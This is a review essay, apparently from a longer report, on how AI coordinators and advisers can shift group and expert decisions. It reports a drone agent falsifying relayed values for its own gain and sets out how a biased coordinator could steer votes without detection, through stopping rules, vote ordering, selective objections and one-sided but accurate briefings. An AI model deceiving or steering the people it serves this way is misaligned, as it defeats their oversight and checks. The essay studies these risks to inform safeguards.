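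The gap is consistent but small. The scoring model's scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with human ratings, though this was much higher than for general-purpose models. The model may also give low scores to vague or unusual opinions that the summary does cover. The evidence is therefore stronger for a mild tendency to neglect minorities than for any particular effect size. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities slightly more than their proportional weight, possibly because participants could criticise a draft first.

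The researchers gave GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 model lists of 500 and 1,000 comments and found no consistent advantage for comments near the beginning or the end. This test doesn't support the paper's introduction, which lists order bias among the problems the paper identifies. The finding is compatible with the preference for the beginning of a text that Alessa and colleagues reported, because a single review or interview has a structure that a list of separate comments lacks. It suggests that a coordinator would gain little by rearranging comments before a model summarises them.

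A summary can include someone's view and still get its strength wrong. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave a model one of 112 debating propositions and a stance from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly". The model wrote a short argument for that stance, and a fresh copy of the same model read the argument and picked the stance it expressed. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each proposition and stance. With ordinary prompts, none of the nine models tested recovered the original stance more than 70% of the time.

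| Original stance | Recovered by GPT-4.1 | Recovered by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 96% | 100% |
| Agree | 60% | 15% |
| Neutral | 80% | 70% |
| Disagree | 17% | 14% |
| Disagree strongly | 90% | 98% |

These two models reversed a stance less than 2% of the time on average. They mostly turned moderate views into strong ones. This exaggeration makes no difference in a yes-or-no vote, but it would matter to a coordinator looking for a compromise. A reviewer with a mild objection to a release might accept it with one change, but a summary that presents the objection as strong makes that compromise look hopeless. Neutral reviewers are a problem in any vote, since GPT-5.4 read about 30% of neutral arguments as taking a side. Asking GPT-5.4 to reason first and to check its work as an impartial reviewer raised its overall rate from 59% to 78%.

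The model in the experiment worked from a bare label such as "agree", whereas a real person's message would give it more to work with. To see where the errors arose, nine people read 100 of GPT-5.4's arguments about whether humanity should abandon AI. Most readers saw disagreement in each of the 20 arguments meant to express mild agreement, so the error was in the writing. People recognised mild disagreement correctly, but the model read it as strong. The check covered only one proposition, which is an unusual one for an AI to argue about.

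All these studies concern finished texts, and a summary in the middle of a live discussion could also change what the participants say next.

### A relay that misreported the values

The changes described so far could all happen without any motive. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a reason to mislead. Two agents controlled drones that explored a grid whose squares were each worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a third agent sent four target squares to the first drone, and only that drone could see their values. The first drone passed the squares and their values to its partner, which chose one. The first drone then chose from the rest.

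Both drones had instructions to put the team's total score first and their own score second. Suppose the best two squares are worth 2 and 1. The team gets 3 points whichever drone takes which square, so reporting the values honestly doesn't raise the team's score. But if the relaying drone makes the better square look worse, its partner, which has no way to check, leaves that square for the relaying drone to take.

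Over eight runs of four rounds each, 72 of the 128 values that the relaying drone reported were false (56%), and every run contained some false values. The most common changes were from 2 to 1 and from 1 to 2. In the first round of one run, the drone reported a square worth 2 as worth 0, and a square worth 1 as worth 2. The partner then took the square worth 1, and the relaying drone took the square worth 2. In all four rounds of that run, the partner chose a square worth 1 that the relaying drone had described as worth 2.

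This is good evidence that an agent may misreport without any instruction to deceive. But Huang and colleagues did not test a version without the second objective, so it is unclear how many of the false values came from self-interest and how many from error. In the last round of the same run, the drone described a square worth −1 as worth 1, which could have lost the team points. The relaying drone also took part in the choice and kept what it won. A pure coordinator does neither, so it would need some other stake in the result, such as a reward for getting releases approved. The risk is greatest when two outcomes serve the group's main goal equally well but the coordinator prefers one, because it can then mislead the group without failing at its assigned task.

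### What a fact-check would catch

A common safeguard is to check each statement in a summary against the source. How well this works depends on what the coordinator changed.

| Change | Example | Would the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Falsehood | The review lists two serious bugs and the summary mentions "one serious bug" | Yes, if the checker has the original review |
| Omission | The summary reports that all tests passed, but leaves out that half of them did not run | Usually not, because the statement that remains is true |
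| Change of emphasis | The summary opens with a gain in speed and mentions the bugs in its last line | No |

All 72 of the relaying drone's false values belong in the first row. A simple program could have found them by comparing the numbers the drone received with those it sent. The program would have to read the actual message to the partner, because the drone also wrote the report of what it had passed on.

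False statements about opinions are harder to catch. If a coordinator presents a mild objection as a strong one, a model checking the summary may make the same mistake. In the test with human readers, GPT-5.4 agreed with the majority's reading of an argument 47% of the time, compared with 74% for an individual person. It is safer for each reviewer to record its position as a number and for a program to pass that number on unchanged.

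To find omissions, the checker has to take each fact in the source and look for it in the summary. Lee and colleagues found the missing caveats this way. But a summary 4% as long as its source must leave out nearly everything, so somebody still has to judge which omissions matter. To check emphasis, a team can give the full source to one set of fresh reviewers and the summary to another, and see whether they vote differently. Doing this for every decision would defeat the purpose of summarising, but testing a random sample would show how often the summaries change the result.

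None of these checks would expose the coordinator that chose a lenient test. Its report of the result is accurate, complete and fairly worded, and a reviewer who goes back to the source finds only the same result. To detect the slant, the reviewers would have to ask how often bad releases pass the test.

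## Running a live discussion and deciding when it ends

A coordinator that runs a live discussion summarises it and also decides who is prompted to speak, which remarks get a reply, whether voters can see how the vote is going, and when the discussion ends. Human facilitators have long had these powers, and several recent experiments have given some of them to language models.

### Dividing money between charities

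In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 879 people help divide a real $7,200 among nine charities. They worked in groups of three over three rounds, with three of the charities in each round. Each person privately proposed a split, discussed it with the others by text for up to five minutes, and then privately gave a final split. Groups whose members' final splits were closer together had more influence on the donations, so people had a reason to agree.

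One of the two studies, with 204 people, compared facilitators built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini, each with a short prompt to help the group reach consensus. The other, with 675 people, used only Gemini. Each group had three rounds in random order: one with no facilitator, one with a facilitator that mainly summarised, and one with a facilitator that looked for problems such as premature agreement and usually responded with questions.

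The facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, which had little room to rise because the median group scored 100 out of 100 after its discussion. But they did shift some money away from the Global Fund for Women. It received 5.5 percentage points less of the round's budget in groups with the questioning facilitator than in groups without a facilitator, and 3.8 points less in groups with the summarising facilitator. Nobody had given the facilitators a favourite charity, so any influence was unintended, and a team that monitored only agreement would have missed it.

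From reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators turned unusual proposals into anchors. Suppose one member suggests giving a charity only 5% of the budget. The others might ignore it, but if the facilitator repeats it in a recap and asks for reactions, later proposals start from 5%. The facilitators also tended to cause larger shifts in funding for charities that people disagreed about more, which fits this explanation. However, repeating unusual proposals would not by itself push a charity's share in one direction, since some would be high and others low. For the average share to fall, the facilitators must have repeated mostly low proposals for that charity. Testing this would require an experiment that controls which proposals the facilitator repeats.

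The analysis of single charities was also exploratory. With nine charities and two kinds of facilitator, there were 18 comparisons, so some differences will appear by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for either shift for the Global Fund for Women (p < 0.001 for both). But the two shifts are not independent, because both compare a facilitator with the same unfacilitated discussions. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to the charity, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share. A repeat of the study with the charity named in advance would be much more convincing.

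Participants in the second study preferred having a facilitator. They most often praised its recaps or its questions, and many added that it made sure everyone was heard. Yet messages were no more evenly spread among the three members than without a facilitator, and the members together sent 14 messages per round instead of 15. The summarising facilitator wrote an average of 186 words per round, while the three members wrote 128 between them. People also didn't report feeling more heard when they rated each round just after it ended, with an average of 4.4 out of 5 with each facilitator and 4.5 without one. A group's satisfaction with its coordinator is therefore weak evidence that the coordinator is neutral.

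The study had no human facilitators, so it cannot show whether a person would have moved the money the same way. Its discussions were also short and mostly friendly, and everyone had the same information about the charities.

### When each member holds different facts

A facilitator may help more when members know different things. Psychologists study such groups with hidden-profile tasks, in which the best option becomes clear only when members combine their facts. Groups often fail these tasks because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

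Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 414 people in groups of three to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each group had ten ratings of every candidate. All three members saw four of these ratings, and each member also saw two that the others didn't. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own information pointed to a different person.

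A third of the groups had no facilitator. In another third, a facilitator wrote to the whole group. In the rest, each member had a facilitator whose messages only they could see. Whenever someone posted a message, GPT-5 scored three possible responses from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate by presenting an alternative. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that response. It could read the chat but not the members' information sheets, so it did not know which candidate was best.

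All three members chose the best candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (33%), compared with 26 of 46 (57%) with either kind of facilitator, shared or private. Groups with a shared facilitator brought up an average of 2.3 of the six private ratings of the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Private facilitators did not clearly change this number, but their groups repeated commonly known facts about half as often. Members sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice with both kinds of facilitator.

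The size of the improvement depends partly on how success was defined. A group succeeded only if all three members chose the best candidate, and facilitated groups were much more likely to be unanimous. Some of the gain may therefore come from groups where two members already had the right answer and the third changed their mind. The facilitators might have made less difference if groups had decided by majority vote.

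An earlier experiment found no improvement in decisions. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose a city to host a sporting event after ten minutes of discussion. The table shows how attractive each city looked to each member, measured as the number of favourable facts minus the number of unfavourable facts.

| Facts available | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
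|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts together | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| One member's facts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Another member's facts | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Each of the other three members' facts | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Groups had to choose a city, and every member started out preferring Myloria, although Eldoron was clearly the best. A GPT-4o facilitator got groups to mention about three more facts than groups without a facilitator. Every member contributed something new in 61% of the groups it facilitated, compared with 39% of unfacilitated groups. But only 23% of groups with the GPT-4o facilitator chose Eldoron, compared with 31% of unfacilitated groups and 30% of groups facilitated by another participant. These differences in choice could easily be due to chance.

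The groups often had the facts they needed. Of those with the GPT-4o facilitator, 63% would have chosen Eldoron if they had added up the points for every fact mentioned. Their choices followed the facts about Myloria, their original favourite, more closely than those about Eldoron, so they seem to have given too much weight to information about Myloria.

This may explain why the two experiments had different results. Alsobay and colleagues gave all five members the same wrong favourite, so nobody had much reason to argue. The hiring groups began with three different favourites, which forced them to compare what they knew. The facilitators also behaved differently. GPT-4o sent a message every 90 seconds and tried to encourage people to contribute and keep track of pros and cons, while the newer GPT-5 chose when to speak and could challenge an emerging consensus. It is impossible to say which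 of these differences mattered most.

A coordinator with a favourite could also exploit the role of devil's advocate by raising objections whenever the group was settling on someone else and staying quiet when its own candidate was ahead. Each objection would look like good practice, and only a record of when it objected, and to which candidates, would reveal the pattern. The facilitator that Córdova and colleagues built had little basis for a favourite because it could not see the ratings. A team could copy this arrangement when it needs a coordinator only to manage the conversation, although a coordinator that reads a long enough discussion will have most of the members' information.

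### Moderators who take a side

A researcher has to assign a moderator's view at random to measure how far it can move a group. Spada and Vreeland (2013), in *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, did this with 107 students in a politics course at Yale. The students voted on their own coursework, and the result was binding on the whole class. Before voting, they discussed the options for 15 minutes in 24 small groups, without knowing they were in an experiment.

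A graduate student moderated each group. Neutral moderators read out remarks that favoured neither option. The others read out three short scripted arguments for one option, at the beginning, middle and end of the discussion, and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke. They could do nothing else to persuade anyone, and some complained that the script paralysed them.

In the discussion of written work, students chose between writing three short papers and writing one short paper and one long one. With neutral moderators, 17% voted for the option with the long paper. Moderators who argued for that option raised its support by about 20 percentage points, and those who argued against it lowered support by about 14. The second figure is less certain because the option had little support to lose. In a later discussion about exams, moderators also shifted about 20% of the vote towards the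 less popular option.

This design comes close to measuring the coordinator effect, because the moderators differed only in which position they argued for, and that was assigned at random. A student's probability of voting for the long paper differed by roughly 35 percentage points between moderators with opposite leanings. But the coordinator effect concerns the group's decision, and most students still preferred three short papers even after hearing the case against them, though the same shift would have decided a close vote.

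Spada and Vreeland could not separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of learning what the moderator thought. They also suspected that moderators elsewhere had more influence than they had estimated. Spada had watched moderators of budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, interrupt people, shout at them and threaten to withhold funding from their projects.

Other studies of human moderators have found mixed results. In a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe that randomly assigned moderators to groups, differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in the groups' answers. Another experiment compared active and passive moderators who kept their opinions to themselves and found no consistent difference in people's views. A moderator's opinions may therefore matter more than how often they intervene, though the charity study suggests that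 a facilitator without an obvious opinion can still affect the result.

Even a rule about taking turns can change votes. Some of the Yale groups had to let everyone speak once before anyone spoke twice. In the discussion of written work, this rule raised support for the less popular option by about 17 percentage points, nearly as much as a moderator did by arguing for it. The rule had no clear effect in the discussion of exams, where the minority was even smaller. A coordinator might therefore influence the vote without expressing an opinion, by choosing the speaking rule after learning who is in the minority.

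A moderator can also push for agreement without favouring either side. In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two copies of gpt-oss-20B debate 100 controversial topics for five rounds, instructed to be contrarian and to persuade. A third model moderated, either neutrally or as a "Consensus Builder". With the neutral moderator, the debaters' final positions ranged from close agreement to wide disagreement. With the consensus builder, far fewer debates ended in wide disagreement, although the debaters' reported confidence in their arguments barely changed (about 0.78 out of 1).

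This is evidence that a moderator's style can affect how a debate between models ends. But Reza measured agreement by how similar the two final statements were in meaning, which doesn't show which debater gave way. The debaters might also have adopted the same conciliatory language while still disagreeing about what to do. They were small models, and their reports of their own confidence may not mean much.

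### Showing the running tally

A coordinator can influence a vote by letting voters see how others have voted, even if it says nothing about the options. *Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four models that worked together on difficult science questions. Each model could propose an answer or vote for one already proposed. The models could not see earlier votes in the standard version, but in another version they could see who had voted for what, and why.

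Tian and colleagues found that the answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when votes were hidden and 67.8% when they were visible. A good answer is likely to attract the first vote and then win, which would explain some of the link, but the increase of nearly 14 percentage points suggests that the models were also following each other. Some gave an answer's existing majority as a reason to vote for it. Visible votes led to faster agreement, but the models sometimes settled too early. The researchers did not report how visible votes affected accuracy.

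When reviewers can see earlier votes, it matters who votes first. Suppose three of five reviewers slightly prefer to hold a release and two prefer to go ahead. If the coordinator asks those two first and shows their votes to the others, only one of the three has to follow them to create a majority for going ahead. Showing the tally only when the coordinator's preferred option is ahead would have a similar effect.

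Showing who wrote each answer also changed the vote. GPT-5's answer won 29.8% of the time with names hidden and 40.9% with names shown. Models also voted for their own answers more often when names were shown, and the share of votes ending in a tie rose from 14.1% to 23.2%. A coordinator that can show or hide names can therefore help a well-known model or make a decision harder to reach.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when many agents choose one after another. It adapts Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose from 48 unfamiliar songs. Each AI agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose without seeing others' recommendations. Other agents, in separate groups of 720, saw how many recommendations each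 song already had. In half of those groups, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

Every model's recommendations changed when agents could see the counts. Groups that started from the same conditions ended up with different favourites, because early choices led later agents to choose the same songs. For all 13 models, when the list put popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did. In a real committee, a coordinator that could choose who votes first would have considerable influence over the result.

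People also herd, but in 15 of the 16 original human groups, later choices were closer to the songs' independent appeal than earlier ones. The AI groups did not consistently correct themselves in this way. The people listened to real songs and downloaded the ones they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics and made recommendations, so Hashemi and colleagues treat the human results as a benchmark, not a controlled comparison.

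More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 stayed about as close to its independent choices as people did when popular songs came first. Today's leading models may herd even less on a task this simple. But the agents had no reason to conform and no way to talk to each other, and arguments or pressure from other agents could make herding stronger. A committee is also much smaller than a group of 720, and reviewers judging a release can use evidence, which matters less when choosing songs.

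The obvious protection is to collect all the votes before showing any of them. Software can do this easily, and hiding the authors' names takes one more step.

### Choosing when to stop

Developers often stop a debate between models after a fixed number of rounds or as soon as the models agree. Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, instead trained a model to decide when to stop. After each round, it reads the debaters' latest answers and either asks for another round, up to a limit of five, or ends the debate and writes the final answer itself. During training, it received one reward for stopping when at least one debater had the right answer and continuing when none did, and a second reward for giving the right answer when it stopped.

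With two debaters based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, this trained moderator scored 67.2% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 61.8% for majority voting. When the moderator chose only when to stop and a majority vote picked the answer, the score was 62.4%. Across five tests, this version scored between 1.1 percentage points below and 1.6 points above ordinary majority voting. Most of the improvement required the moderator to choose the answer as well as the stopping point, which a coordinator without a vote could not do.

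The power to stop a discussion can matter much more to a coordinator that has a favourite answer than to one seeking the correct answer. Hu and colleagues trained their moderator to recognise when a correct answer had appeared, which is difficult, whereas a biased coordinator only has to recognise when its favourite is ahead.

Suppose five reviewers are deciding whether to release or hold, and each is initially equally likely to prefer either. The coordinator polls them after every round and may end the discussion at any point. The last poll becomes the decision. A coordinator that wants a release stops as soon as release has a majority. Otherwise, it says the group needs more time, until it runs out of rounds. The table shows how often release wins under two assumptions about how opinions change between polls.

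| Maximum number of rounds | One random reviewer chooses again at random | All five reviewers choose again at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 66% | 88% |
| 5 | 75% | 97% |

A coordinator that wants to hold can use the same method. With three rounds, release then wins only 34% of the time if one reviewer reconsiders between polls, and 12% if all of them do. The coordinator effect is therefore 0.32 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, and it would be zero with a fixed number of rounds. The coordinator doesn't have to persuade anyone or misreport a poll. It only waits for opinion to shift its way, so the method can't work if reviewers never change their minds. None of these experiments gave a coordinator a preferred outcome and let it choose when to stop. How much this matters in practice depends on how much reviewers' opinions move.

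The same bias can arise by accident. A team might tell its coordinator to continue the discussion until the reviewers agree on how to ship the release, without noticing that the discussion will then stop if they vote to release but continue if they vote to hold. A coordinator could also treat a vote to hold as a sign that the reviewers have not finished.

Fixing the number of rounds in advance removes the coordinator's power to decide when the discussion ends, though it can lead to some unnecessary discussion. It also prevents the coordinator from adding rounds to make further proposals, although a known deadline can help an agenda setter facing forward-looking voters. To save time, a program could instead stop the discussion when any four of the five reviewers agree on either option, and otherwise hold a final vote after the last round. The program should also hide the polls from the coordinator,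 which could otherwise see which reviewers were undecided and direct its next summary or question at them.

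## Advising the human who makes the final decision

Many coordinators prepare a decision for one person instead of a voting group. In the release example, the coordinator could brief a release manager who decides alone. It couldn't order votes or show a tally, but it would still make recommendations on the smaller questions that come up before the final decision. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that, in such work, the agent runs the numbers and advises while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

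### A coin flip for each decision

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption in a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They recruited 50 professionals who work on causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect. Each analyst spent about an hour with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, evaluating an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised the service, and its farms could choose whether to join. The analysts estimated how much the service raised productivity, then recommended extending it to every farm or ending it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%.

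The task involved five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists as follows.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Adjusted levels | Difference-in-differences |
| Farms to assess | All members | Enrolled farms only |
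| Weighting | By production | Every farm equally |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

One of these decisions, the choice of measure, can by itself reverse an analyst's conclusion. Suppose the service raises crop yield per hectare by 6%, but the farms that follow its advice spend 5% more per hectare on running costs. Yield per unit of cost then rises by only about 1%. An analyst would find that the service meets the board's target when measuring yield per hectare, but falls well short when measuring yield per unit of cost. Either measure is reasonable, since a cooperative may care about total output or about getting more from its spending.

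For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, reports that hidden instructions told the agent to promote its assigned option, but also to stay honest, not to alter the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

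The analysts were randomly assigned an agent that leaned one way or the other, so the difference between the two groups' choices measures the effect of the leaning. This is the same comparison as the coordinator effect, with one human in place of a committee. However, the agent also wrote the code and ran the analysis, so it was more involved than a coordinator that only writes a briefing.

### What the analysts chose

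On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. About 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent leaned towards it and about 14% did when the agent leaned against it, a difference of 72 percentage points. The moderators at Yale had about half as much effect, but their students were voting on their own coursework and probably already had views about it, while many of the analysts may have had no opinion beforehand on how to weight farms.

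Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four effects that they planned to estimate.

| Effect of the agent's leaning on | Size in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
| The final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side one has already taken | 53 | below 0.001 |

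The last row covers analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued with them. KIberblick reports that they switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, which implies that they switched only about 7% of the time when it agreed. In most cases there was no disagreement to resolve. The agent stated its side first in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

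The agent influenced the analysts by "making the case for only one option", in the researchers' words, and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. It didn't deceive anyone about the data, so a coordinator could steer a decision this way and still pass a check of every statement it made.

The analysts' own accounts revealed little of the agent's influence. They usually remembered their decisions correctly, and just over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They may still have been aware of its influence, since people asked to justify a statistical method will naturally give reasons for the method rather than say who suggested it. The trial also doesn't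 show which analysts the agent persuaded and which just went along with it. In either case, a release manager's written reasons would be poor evidence of how much the coordinator had shaped the decision.

### How early choices reach the recommendation

The agent's leaning on the final question had a much smaller apparent effect. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy when the agent favoured it, but chance would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time if the leaning had no effect. The result is compatible with either no direct influence or a substantial one.

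By that stage, however, the agent had already influenced the choices behind the estimate. Suppose large farms gain 1% from the service and small farms gain 6%. If large farms are a fifth of the membership but grow four fifths of the crop, the average gain is 2% when the analyst weights farms by production and 5% when every farm counts equally. The board's target lies between these figures, so an agent that only argued for a weighting could change the recommendation without saying whether to keep the service.

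In an exploratory analysis, outside the four registered estimates, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict each analyst's recommendation from the agent's leanings on the four analytical decisions. Those leanings, which were set by coin flips, were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. With about 50 recommendations, the sampling error on the 82% is around 11 points in either direction, and a repeat of the trial should register this test in advance. The result does fit the task, because the early choices determine the estimate, which largely determines whether the service meets the target.

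The answers to the earlier questions can settle the conclusion, as in premise-based voting. A team that checked only whether its coordinator pushed for a particular final decision could miss most of the coordinator's influence.

### Was following the agent a mistake?

Research on overreliance normally counts how often people accept wrong advice, but both options in this trial were defensible, so following the agent wasn't an error in that sense. An analyst with no strong view might sensibly accept a capable colleague's suggestion because there is some judgement behind it, whereas the agent's suggestion came from a coin flip. The result shows that the analysts' review seldom filtered out an arbitrary preference. It doesn't show that they were careless, because they couldn't have known about the coin flip.

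People can also follow an agent to a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to criticism at work. Each decision had four options, one of them designed to be the best. Some participants consulted a neutral AI adviser, and others one with a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. The hidden aim shifted preferences towards the inferior option by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 87% of participants still called the adviser with a hidden aim helpful, and 79% said the same of a version that also used established influence tactics, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The participants were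 not experts doing professional work, but the results give less reason to expect that users would notice and resist once the advice became bad.

A stronger defence of the analysts is that the agent improved their work in other ways. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The coin flips assigned leanings, not access to the agent, so they don't support this comparison, but the differences are large. A company could reasonably accept some influence over its judgement calls in return for far fewer serious mistakes.

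The benefit may depend on how people use the agent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying experience of data science took the same hiring assessment with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often gave up some progress to break the task down and examine the agent's output. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the difference in results may partly reflect what kind of people delegated more.

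Even if the agent reduces errors, checking for errors won't reveal its influence on judgement calls. Turner notes that the code and calculations can all be correct while the recommendation depends on choices the analyst barely considered.

### How far the trial's results apply

Fifty people is a small sample, but each made four analytical decisions, and a 72-point effect is too large to be a fluke. The finding about recommendations is less certain because each analyst made only one. KIberblick also reports that the researchers registered their plan after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the best result. Almost any reasonable analysis would find the 72-point effect, so the late registration matters more for borderline results such as the 17-point one.

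IT之家 reports that research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how much the agent influenced people, but a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years of professional experience or less. An agricultural economist might have had firm views on which measure of productivity to use. The data were also synthetic and the cooperative fictional, so the recommendation would not affect anyone.

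The biggest reason for caution is that the researchers told the agent to take a side. An ordinary agent might argue less firmly or volunteer both options, so the 86% figure may overstate its influence. It would still not be neutral, since the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs in a check without assigned leanings.

When agents share a default, teams that work separately can appear to have reached the same choice independently. Suppose ten teams study the same question separately, and each follows its agent's choice of productivity measure 86% of the time. If a coin flip set each agent's preference, the teams would split about evenly on average. If all the agents had the same default, eight or nine teams would choose the same measure, and an outsider might mistake this for strong independent agreement. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of such false consensus and of a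 loss of independence in AI safety reviews.

### Showing the choices an agent made unasked

An agent that receives an incomplete request has to fill the gaps. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif et al., 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and six adults. The agent finds a price that matches the website, and the teacher checks it and approves the purchase. At the entrance the teacher has to pay a surcharge, because the agent assumed that all the children lived in the state. The teacher's check missed this assumption because the teacher hadn't realised that residency affected the price.

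Agents can ask about each gap, but constant questions defeat the purpose of delegating. The researchers, most of them at the University of Washington, proposed letting the agent finish and then showing the user other paths it could have taken. They tested this with 48 people and a data-analysis agent. Participants answered a question, saw one or more AI-generated analyses, and then answered again. When they saw only one analysis, its result was at the extreme end of the range that defensible analyses would produce.

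Researchers measured deference by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first answer toward the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who starts at 10, sees advice of 50 and ends at 40 has moved three quarters of the way, a weight of 0.75. People who saw several analyses gave less weight to the extreme result, and their final answers were closer to the middle of the range. Pipeline Mag's *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written article, reports that deference fell by 0.63 standard deviations and review took about 138 seconds longer. Participants found the task more demanding, although a small part of the increase was useful engagement with the problem. Without help, they rarely suggested a specific alternative to the agent's choices.

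Showing people nine alternative analyses had no clear advantage over showing them three, and people reported slightly more useful mental effort with three. According to Pipeline Mag, the participants were novice analysts from one university, and experts had built the alternatives. The study supports showing people a few good alternatives, but it doesn't establish that an agent can find good ones by itself.

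*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, describes Sidecar, a prototype that shows people an agent's choices while it is still working. The researchers first interviewed 12 daily users of agents. Ten often watched an agent's progress to catch mistakes, but mostly found its running record hard to follow. Sidecar is a side panel in which a separate model reads that record and lists decisions that the user's request left open. For example, in a web tool for organising a shared meal, the agent had chosen a formula for the number of dishes, and clicking on that decision showed the code behind it. The panel also suggests new ideas, but it can't itself change the agent's work.

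Sixteen people each completed one task with the panel and one without it. Half built small web tools and the other half made short videos.

| Median result | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of (out of 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (out of 7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental demand (out of 7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Length of each wait for the agent | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |

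Six people discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was running and they could still stop or redirect it. The main results are ratings and records of where people spent their time, so they don't measure whether people deferred to the agent less. People spent extra effort rather than extra time waiting, partly because some suggestions were too far ahead or concerned the wrong kind of detail. For example, a designer without a coding background wanted to know where the agent had found a font, not how it had chosen an algorithm. The study was also a single lab session with little at stake, and five participants said that novelty had contributed to their interest.

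People given a choice don't necessarily make it independently. In *Atlas* (2026), one researcher whose agent sometimes listed options with reasons said he followed its top recommendation 80% of the time. The agent may have been right that often, but giving someone a ranked list with reasons is also a way of recommending an option.

Whoever writes the display also chooses which alternatives appear, which is one of the coordinator's powers. A coordinator with a preference for shipping could show the release manager three other ways to assess the release that all support shipping, making the conclusion look more robust than it is. Using a separate model to find the unasked decisions, as Sidecar does, helps only if that model doesn't share the coordinator's preferences.

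### Asking for the human's view first

KIberblick reports several proposals from the trial's authors. Agents could show the user the decision points during the work, ask for the user's view before giving their own, and present the best argument for each option. The trial tested none of these proposals because it compared only agents with opposite leanings, but some of its results are relevant to them.

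The agent stated its side before the analyst in 77% of decisions, so asking for the analyst's view first would usually change who speaks first. It might change the outcome less often, since analysts who had already taken a side kept it only 40% of the time when the agent disagreed. That is higher than the 14% of all decisions in which analysts went against the agent, but analysts who spoke up early probably held stronger views to begin with. If the coordinator asks a manager who has no view, the manager may only guess.

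A recorded first answer is useful even if the person later abandons it. If the release manager writes "hold", reads the coordinator's briefing and then approves the release, the company can see that the briefing may have changed the decision and ask which argument was responsible. The change may well be an improvement. Herdağdelen and colleagues say a way to measure how much experts defer is needed, and these records would help with that over many decisions. The coordinator should finish its briefing before it sees the manager's answer, because otherwise it could aim its arguments at whatever the manager was unsure about.

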